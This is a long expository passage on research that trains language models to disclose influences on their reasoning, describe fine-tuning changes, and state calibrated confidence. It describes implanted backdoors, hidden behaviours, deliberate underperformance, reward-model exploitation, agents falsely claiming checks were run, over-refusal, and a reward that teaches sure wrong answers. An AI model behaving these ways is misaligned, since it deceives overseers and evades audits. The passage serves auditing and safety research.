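The G-mean is zero if the reasoning never reveals a cue, because recall is then zero, or if the simulator flags every answer, because the false-alarm rate is then 1. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false-alarm rate stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to report a cue every time.

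Describing the test in the prompt also helped, but much less than training did. It left Qwen3-235B's G-mean 25 points below what training achieved. With the rewriting step, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting needed more than ten. On cues that the model had not seen in training, it scored 81% with rewriting and about 67% without.

The donut example suggests that training may have changed how the model decides as well as how it explains its decisions. The model now works out its own answer in writing, then openly defers to the user. That change would make the text a better guide to the decision, but it wouldn't show that the model had become better at reporting a hidden process. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider training on written reasoning unsafe for the most advanced models, because it could encourage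 them to deceive. Here the training rewards disclosure, but only of the kinds of influence it tests for.

The method worked poorly on cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues that favor an answer. Hase and Potts connect this to language models' known difficulties with negation.

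It also did little for more general explanations. Hase and Potts changed the question itself instead of removing a cue, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases. The simulator had to predict the model's new answer from its original reasoning. On SNLI, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the other datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became more consistent, not because its reasoning became more informative, and on MMLU it didn't rise at all. A reason that lets someone predict the answer to a related question is closer to what people usually want from an explanation than a statement that a particular sentence in the prompt had an effect.

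## Can a model be trained to describe what fine-tuning changed in it?

Describing a change in behavior across thousands of prompts is harder than explaining one decision. Fine-tuning causes such changes, and developers don't always know about them. For example, a model fine-tuned on ordinary customer-service conversations may also start refusing fewer harmful requests. An auditor may not be able to check the training data, because it may be too large to read or belong to someone else. If the model could describe how its behavior changed, the auditor would know which behaviors to test.

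### What models report without special training

In January 2025, Betley, Bao and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* that models can sometimes describe a behavior they learned only from examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites their case of a model that learned to write insecure code and could then state that its code was insecure, without being trained to describe itself.

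*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. One model learned to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it steers a person into saying a secret word without saying the word itself. The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 82–85% about code and 56–72% about the secret word.

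Many of these questions name the behavior, so the model only has to pick a side. Bozoukov and colleagues also reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single fixed vector to a model's activations. A constant push toward risk could make a model choose riskier gambles and also say "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without examining its own choices. The vectors were specific to their subjects. When the researchers added the vector for gambles and asked the model about its code, only 18–22% of the answers counted as self-aware.

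In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault becomes harmful in general. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions of the same material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first fine-tuning and fell to 0.19 after the retraining. Across 15 models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with harmfulness measured on 320 provocative prompts.

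Despite that correlation, the self-ratings contain an error that would matter to an auditor. After retraining, the trivia models' self-rating for harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, and the original models had averaged 0.07. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because the measured score uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt, but the self-ratings still fell much more than the measured harmfulness did.

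### Making models whose changes are known

To train models to give better reports, researchers need many fine-tuned models and a true description of what changed in each. Such descriptions rarely exist, so in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose each description first and then fine-tuned a copy of a model to fit it.

Goel and colleagues' method, diff interpretation tuning, trains one LoRA adapter that makes any fine-tuned copy of a model describe how it differs from the original. In one experiment, each copy was trained to bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers made 4,760 copies with different topics, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. They asked every copy "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code,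 and a judge model rated the answer's similarity to the true topic from 1 to 5.

Copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another model, which guessed the topic from a copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions, averaged 1.38. With the adapter, the score stayed above 4.5 even when the topic was hidden behind a kind of trigger that was not used in the adapter's training.

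Another adapter learned to reconstruct news headlines. Each copy of the model had been fine-tuned on 100 invented stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, but had never seen the headline itself. The adapter averaged 4.22 on Qwen3-4B.

Each adapter did little better than no adapter on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, compared with 1.00 without an adapter, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, compared with 1.21. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small size and low variety of their training data.

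They also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. They suggest this is because a copy only has to recognize the code when it appears, and working out the code from that ability is harder. The failure isn't inevitable, since *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make models name triggers they could not name before.

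### One adapter for hundreds of altered copies

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept the basic method but used larger models and more varied behaviors, and added a training stage to discourage invented reports. They consider model size the most important of these changes. For their main experiments, they made 682 altered copies of Llama-3.3-70B in eight categories.

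| Category | Copies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
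| Harmful behavior, often among harmless quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
| Deliberate underperformance | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |

To implant most behaviors, the researchers instructed a model to show the behavior, kept the replies that did, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on those replies. They also removed clues that would have made the behavior too easy to describe. For instance, if a reply stated the rule "always choose the cheapest home", they removed the rule and kept the choice.

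They then trained the introspection adapter, A, to minimize this loss:

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x)], where p comes from the model M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A

- M is the original model, and the sign ⊕ means applying an adapter to it.
- Δᵢ is the LoRA adapter that implanted behavior i. Both M and Δᵢ stay fixed.
- A is the introspection adapter, the only part that training changes.
- x is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics.
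- y is the true description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
- p(y | x) is the probability that the combined model gives this description in reply to the question.
- E is the average over copies and questions.

The negative logarithm turns a low probability into a large penalty. The penalty is 0 for a description with a probability of 1, 0.69 for one with a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the penalty on the true descriptions by making them more likely.

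All the copies share the same A, so A can't succeed by memorizing one answer. A copy that downplays fire risks and a copy that mentions tidal pools may get the same question but need different answers, and they differ only in Δᵢ. To reduce the loss on both, A has to make the answer depend on what Δᵢ changed. A could still memorize the answers for individual training copies, so the tests use held-out copies.

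This training alone left the adapter prone to inventing behaviors. Shenoy and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of the copies, had the adapter describe them, and had a judge model score each description from 1 to 10. If a copy deliberately fails number theory problems, a report that it underperforms on math gets a 7. A description that would fit any assistant, such as "I try to be helpful", gets about 3, and an invented behavior gets 1 or 2.

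The researchers paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with descriptions of the same copy that scored at least two points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the better description in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Adding DPO made the reports more accurate on held-out copies and on models other researchers had built.

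### How well the adapter finds hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 altered versions of Llama-3.3-70B for testing auditing methods. The researchers trained 14 behaviors into the model, such as subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They implanted each behavior in two ways, through example conversations and through documents that describe the model behaving that way. The models often disclosed their behavior when asked, so the researchers used two further kinds of training to prevent this.

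In the standard test, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and it succeeds if any guess is right. Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded 59% of the time with their adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. With the best tool that reads the model's internals, a separate model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded 44% of the time. When the researchers questioned the models directly, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

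The adapter's lead may be smaller than these figures suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that writes many varied openings and has the audited model continue them, and 35.5% for an agent that can only chat. The adapter's 59% comes from a separate experiment, so the one-point difference is weak evidence of which tool is better.

Researchers had trained another model to exploit biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this aim. The model had 52 behaviors that served the aim. Across 100 questions, it reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never reported that it was trying to obtain high reward scores. The adapter had learned to report one behavior per model, so it had no training in connecting several behaviors to a common purpose.

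Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models that they had covertly altered to weaken their safeguards, and it revealed the weakening at least once in seven of them.

### Larger models and more varied training

To study the effect of size, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on three Qwen3 models without the DPO stage. On held-out copies, the share of answers that correctly described the behavior rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so the larger models gained more from the training. Much smaller adapters also worked fairly well, which suggests that the models already held much of the information.

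More varied training helped mainly with familiar kinds of behavior. On the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out copies rose from 20.5% after training on one category to 64.4% after training on seven. On AuditBench models, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then leveled off. A developer worried about a particular kind of behavior can include examples of it in the training, but the AuditBench result gives less reason to expect that an adapter will find a kind nobody thought of.

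Adding a category to the training data could even make the adapter worse. On Llama-3.3-70B, adapters correctly described harmful AuditBench behaviors in an average of 40.5% of answers when trained without the benign roles, and 25.6% when trained with them. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that training on 100 copies of the model playing well-meaning experts biased the adapter against reporting harmful behavior. If so, its reports depend partly on what was common in its training.

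An auditor may also want to know about behaviors that the original model had before fine-tuning. To test whether an adapter can report these, Shenoy and colleagues used an AuditBench model as the original, made altered copies of it, and trained an adapter to report only the newly added behaviors. They did this for two AuditBench behaviors, neither of which the models disclosed without an adapter. The adapter reported these behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers implanted them after training the adapter, but in 8% and 10% when the original model already had them.

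We would expect the training loss to cause a drop. All the training copies had the older behavior, but none of the correct answers mentioned it, so training favored leaving it out. Shenoy and colleagues were surprised that the adapter still reported it sometimes.

### Invented reports

The adapter's main weakness is that it often reports behaviors a model doesn't have. When a model shows none of the behaviors from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway. The problem is especially bad with the original model. Every model copy used to train the adapter had a behavior to describe, so the adapter never learned to report that nothing had changed.

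Shenoy and colleagues point out that the accuracy figures measure how often the adapter describes a behavior that is really there, not how often it invents one.

A test on two models from the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of the size of the problem. The institute had trained them to underperform deliberately, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance. But so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which had no such behavior. Suppose that one in ten of the models an auditor examines underperforms deliberately. By Bayes' rule, a single claim would raise the probability from 10% to only about 19%:

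(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

Asking many questions and comparing the rates would give stronger evidence, but the auditor would need to know how often the adapter produces the same claim about harmless models. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B to measure this on. The details of the claims were also unreliable. The typical claim was that the model would fail a certain kind of question unless given a password, a pattern that came from the adapter's training examples.

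Questions about a named behavior may get more dependable answers than open questions. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, including whether the model had a particular behavior, and the adapter answered questions of that kind correctly more than 90% of the time. Only open questions can bring up behaviors the auditor hadn't considered, but the auditor needs to check each answer against what the model does.

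### From implanted behaviors to measured side effects

The labels used to train introspection adapters describe what the researchers meant to implant, which may differ from what a fine-tuned copy of the model does. Some of the copies with rare quirks never showed their quirk when tested, yet the adapter still learned to report it. Leaving these copies out made no clear difference to the adapter's accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects that nobody chose, so there are no descriptions of them to use as labels.

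In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, took their labels from measurements instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They ran these versions and the two originals on 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful compliance. For each version and category, they calculated

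shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

A shift smaller than 0.08 in either direction counted as "largely unchanged". Shifts from 0.08 up to 0.6 counted as "slightly" safer or riskier, and shifts of 0.6 or more as "substantially" safer or riskier. For example, if a version's average score on fraud rose from 1.2 to 1.5, the adapter was trained to output that the version had become slightly riskier on fraud.

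Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the adapter. If x is the input to a layer, W₀x is the original model's output and Δh is the change from fine-tuning, a standard introspection adapter produces

output = W₀x + Δh + BAx

The adapter's own contribution, BAx, depends only on the layer's input, so it can't respond to Δh separately at that layer. The new version, called the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter, takes the original output and the change as two separate inputs. Leaving out a normalization step, it produces

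output = W₀x + B[A₁W₀x ; A₂Δh]

where the semicolon means placing the two results side by side before B combines them.

The table shows how often each method correctly classified a version as safer, riskier or unchanged. The probe is a classifier trained on the model's activations.

| Test | Original model | Commonest training label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
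| New versions, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| New versions, familiar categories | Gemma | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar versions, new categories | Qwen | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Familiar versions, new categories | Gemma | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New versions, new categories | Qwen | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| New versions, new categories | Gemma | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

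The last two rows most closely match the situation of an auditor facing an unfamiliar model and an unfamiliar risk. In both, the standard adapter did worse than always guessing the most common training label. The delta-aware adapter beat that baseline by eight points on Qwen but by less than one on Gemma. Only about a tenth of the 213 versions were in the test set, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

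On familiar versions in new categories, both adapters scored at least 15 points higher than always guessing the most common label would, but this may be an easier test. A version that became riskier on fraud may well have become riskier on other subjects too, so an adapter could guess the answer by recognizing the version.

Yoshida and colleagues concede that these classification results don't show a clear practical advantage over the probe. Unlike the probe, though, an adapter can also describe a change in words. The researchers trained adapters to write 200- to 300-word reports on how a model's replies had changed, and a judge compared these with reference reports based on the replies themselves. In all six combinations of model and test, both adapters scored higher than the same model without an adapter, and the delta-aware adapter scored highest. Some of this gain may come from learning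 what such a report should look like, since the models without an adapter had no examples to follow.

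## How is a model trained to say what it does not know or cannot do?

A model's competence is easier to label than the side effects of fine-tuning, because many tasks have a known right answer. Researchers ask a model the same question many times, measure the fraction of its answers that are right, and train it to report that fraction. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", so someone must decide how unsure it should be before it declines to answer.

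### Turning right and wrong answers into labels

Suppose a model answers a trivia question 30 times at temperature 1 and gets it right 21 times. Its target for that question is 21/30 = 0.7. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, built such targets out of simple yes-or-no labels. For this question, their training data would contain 21 copies labeled "I know" and 9 labeled "I don't know". If the model gives a probability p of knowing the answer, its loss over the 30 copies is

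L(p) = −21 log p − 9 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where 21/p = 9/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7.

The target is only an estimate of how often the model would be right. For a target of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.08 with 30 samples and 0.14 with 10. A high target also doesn't always mean the model knows something. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

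Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output that gives the probability directly, and trained it together with the rest of the model. They also considered having the model state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major gain from this. On held-out questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated.

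The trained estimate also depended on information in the prompt. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%, although the training had used only questions without articles.

Two months earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, had trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer, as a percentage or as one of five levels. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. The confidence label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, not on the individual question. These labels are easy to compute but crude. As Lin and colleagues point out, the same scheme could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 got most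 two-digit multiplications wrong.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 answers from each model, only one per question. They marked each answer correct or incorrect and trained a LoRA adapter to predict the mark. A single mark is weak evidence of how likely the model is to answer that question correctly, but over many similar questions the marks average out to a probability. About 1,000 marked answers were almost as useful as 20,000, which helps when only an expert can mark them.

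They also penalized the adapter for moving the model's predictions far from the original ones. This cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC hardly changed, rising from 70.2% to 71.6%.

An adapter could do well at this task just by learning which subjects the model finds hard. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues kept the marks but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the questions carried useful information. An adapter trained on this data gave surprisingly good estimates, but they were clearly worse than the original adapter's, so the original had also learned to judge the answers. However, their method uses two sets of weights, since the original model gives the answer and the version with the adapter gives the confidence.

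### Training confidence without spoiling the answers

In later methods, one model both answers the question and states its confidence. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had a model reason, answer and then state its confidence as a multiple of ten. The target for the confidence statement was the share of 10 sampled answers that were right. The training loss covered only that statement, so the model never learned to reproduce its own wrong answers.

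On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.207 to 0.057 and raised its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.81. Its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. The model also checked its work in 20% of its replies, up from under 1.5%, although it had not been trained to.

The drop in calibration error overstates how well the model learned to tell hard problems from easy ones. When Jang and colleagues assigned the confidence labels at random, the error was 0.05 higher than with correct labels but still only about half the untrained model's error, so much of the improvement didn't depend on that ability.

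When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, and the drop was sharp without a penalty for drifting from the original model. This makes the method less useful for anyone who wants a confidence estimate before committing to a task.

Training also needs examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the researchers first kept only the questions for which Gemma 3 4B's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the confidence targets were high, and the training failed. After a revised version of the training, the model separated right answers from wrong ones better, but it stated only 5% or 95% confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 percentage points.

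*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) trains a model on its own sampled answers, each with a confidence phrase attached. Including wrong answers teaches the model when to express doubt, but it could also teach the model those answers, so the method limits how many go into the training data.

*ConfTuner* (2025) takes the probabilities that the model assigns to all the possible confidence levels and scores them together against whether a single answer was right, so it needs no counting. Its scoring rule gives honest confidence the best score. Reinforcement learning can use similar rules, but it can only reinforce confidence statements that the model already produces, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a stage of supervised confidence training before reinforcement learning.

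### Learning to say "I don't know"

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trained models to say whether they were sure of their answers. They ran a model once on each training question and compared its answer with the correct one. They then added "I am sure" to the correct answer in the training data if the two matched, and "I am unsure" if they didn't. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

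The models were scored by average precision, which is high when the most confident answers are the correct ones. On subjects from the MMLU exam that were represented in training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The two smaller models gained less than a point. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, all three gained less than half a point. LLaMA-13B's large gain on MMLU is partly due to its low score after ordinary fine-tuning, which was below the smaller LLaMA-7B's 58.2.

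A model that can look things up needs different labels, because a question it can't answer from memory may be easy with the right document. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore sets each target to an answer or a refusal depending on whether the model can answer the question with retrieved documents.

Some questions are impossible for anyone to answer, for example because they leave out a necessary fact. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decline such questions and then explain why no one can answer them. Unlike a bare "I don't know", the explanation shows the user how to fix the question.

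### The cost of refusing too much

The usual drawback of this training is over-refusal, in which the model declines questions it could have answered. Some scores don't measure this. For example, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only on the questions the model answers, so a model that answered the 10 easiest questions out of 100 and declined the rest could score 100%.

How often a model refuses depends partly on which training questions are labeled "unsure". R-Tuning labels each question based on a single attempt, so a question that the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of being labeled "unsure". In another version, Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times and labeled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". This method needs no answer key to sort the questions, but it labels half of them "unsure" however capable the model is. It would also label a question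 "sure" if the model made the same mistake all ten times.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes a third approach, which changes the training target to "I don't know" whenever the model's accuracy on a question falls below a threshold. The trained models still refused many questions they could answer. One cause is that a model may represent two questions in nearly the same way even though it can answer only one of them correctly. For example, it might give the right capital for one small country but not for its neighbor. Training then pushes it to answer one question and decline the other, and it may end up declining both.

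Even a model that followed its threshold perfectly would withhold some correct answers. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and declines whenever that chance is below 50%. It declines all of them, which avoids about 60 wrong answers and gives up about 40 right ones. Whether declining is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If the model states its confidence as a number, the user can decide which answers to accept. A doctor might ignore any answer below 95%, while someone looking for ideas might accept one at 30%.

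### Foreseeing failure in long tasks

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so a confident mistake can waste a lot of work. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents are overconfident without special training. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that 73% of its finished software patches would work, but only 35% did.

Seeing the finished patch may have made the estimates less useful. GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 when it saw only the task and the existing code, and 0.58 when it also saw the patch. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other two models showed the same pattern. In one case, a model gave a browser patch a 45% chance of success before the patch existed, because it rated itself unlikely to find the name of a required setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

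Overconfidence by itself is easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a formula fitted to past results cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while asking the model to look for bugs cut it only to 0.30. But rescaling leaves the tasks in the same order, so it doesn't help anyone pick out the patches that will fail. Training is worthwhile only if it improves that ranking.

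Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. Each step's label was the final outcome of the attempt, so a sensible step in a failed attempt counted as a failure. The table gives AUROC for a version trained only on recordings of the untrained agent and tested on held-out recordings of that same agent.

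| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Prediction from step number and output length alone | Trained, with those two factors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output beat the trained agent. This makes sense, since an agent still working after many steps is probably stuck. The last column shows that the trained agent had also learned something besides step number and output length, because after the same correction the untrained agent's scores were all close to chance (0.48 to 0.53).

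Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. This training cut the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10 depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its estimates are therefore more useful for deciding whether to hand a task to someone else than for deciding whether to start again.

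Here too, an agent that acted only when confident would stop during many attempts that would have succeeded. In the recordings, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, so they contained about 43% of all the steps in successful attempts. An agent that acted only on those steps would have stopped at the other 57%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on paired tasks to measure unnecessary stops as well as failures to stop.

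These environments are simple, and real software work may be harder to predict. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) argues that a good test of confidence estimates needs failures that are both predictable and silent, meaning that nothing else reveals them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, most failures were silent but hard to predict, and the paper's method brought only a modest gain. The agent's activations may also provide warnings. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used them to predict success on coding and database tasks.

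### How current models do

Training that makes models more capable doesn't necessarily make them better at admitting ignorance. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on 20 datasets with questions they should decline, and found that training for reasoning raised accuracy but made models worse at declining. Larger models were hardly any better at declining than smaller ones. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first in 2026 for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined.

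OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of whether a model admits what it couldn't do. In one, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The other test measures how often a model makes false statements about its coding work, such as claiming to have run a check it never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage it.

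OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehavior, which includes overstated confidence and exaggerated success, in 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses and 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. These tests all measure whether a model discloses a limit it has already run into, which is easier than predicting one. None of them requires the model to give a probability.

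## How should a training reward score stated confidence?

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state a probability along with its answer. The reward should be highest when that probability is honest, and the model should never get a higher reward for giving a worse answer than it could. Some natural choices of reward train the model to give deliberately wrong answers with honest probabilities.

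### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

When a question has a known answer, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models keep making up facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so choosing the model with the highest score also favors guessing.

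This reward also ignores any confidence the model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for correctness alone. The trained model almost always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, but it got only 63% of the questions right. Such training can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on math problems, and its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%.

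### The Brier score

Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the squared difference between them. As a reward it needs a minus sign:

Brier reward = −(q − c)²

A model that says 70% loses 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. If p is the true probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is

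−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The stated confidence q appears only in the first term on the right, which is 0 when q = p and negative otherwise. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The other term, −p(1 − p), is the penalty that remains even when q = p, because the outcome is uncertain.

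### Why a sure error can beat an honest answer

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a model can change p, the probability that its answer is right, by choosing a different answer. If it gives an answer with a 70% chance of being right and honestly states 70% confidence, its expected Brier reward is −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21. Even an answer that is 99% likely to be right has an expected reward of about −0.01. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, the highest possible reward, so the model can maximize its reward by answering every question this way.

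Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued its training with the Brier reward alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and so did its calibration error. (This is an extreme case of a reward that pays a model for being predictable.)

Their remedy is to add 1 for a correct answer:

combined reward = c − (q − c)²

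The expected reward becomes

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If the model honestly states its confidence p, its expected reward is p², which rises with p. An answer it thinks is 60% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one it thinks is 30% likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence still earns 0, but an honest attempt with any chance of being right now earns more on average.

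The bonus for a correct answer has to be large enough relative to the Brier penalty. If the penalty counts double, a model that gives its best answer and honestly states its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. On those questions, the model again earns a higher reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores 0.

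The other well-known proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which pays ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = p, so honesty again pays best. But the penalty has no limit, because ln(1 − q) goes to minus infinity as a wrong answer's confidence approaches 100%. With a bonus of 1 for correctness, an honest answer has an expected reward of

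p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, still worse than a sure error. An honest attempt scores better only when p is above about 0.65. A larger bonus would lower this threshold but not remove it, because for small enough p the logarithmic penalty always outweighs the bonus.

The table gives expected rewards when the stated confidence is honest.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + logarithmic |
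| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (a sure error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
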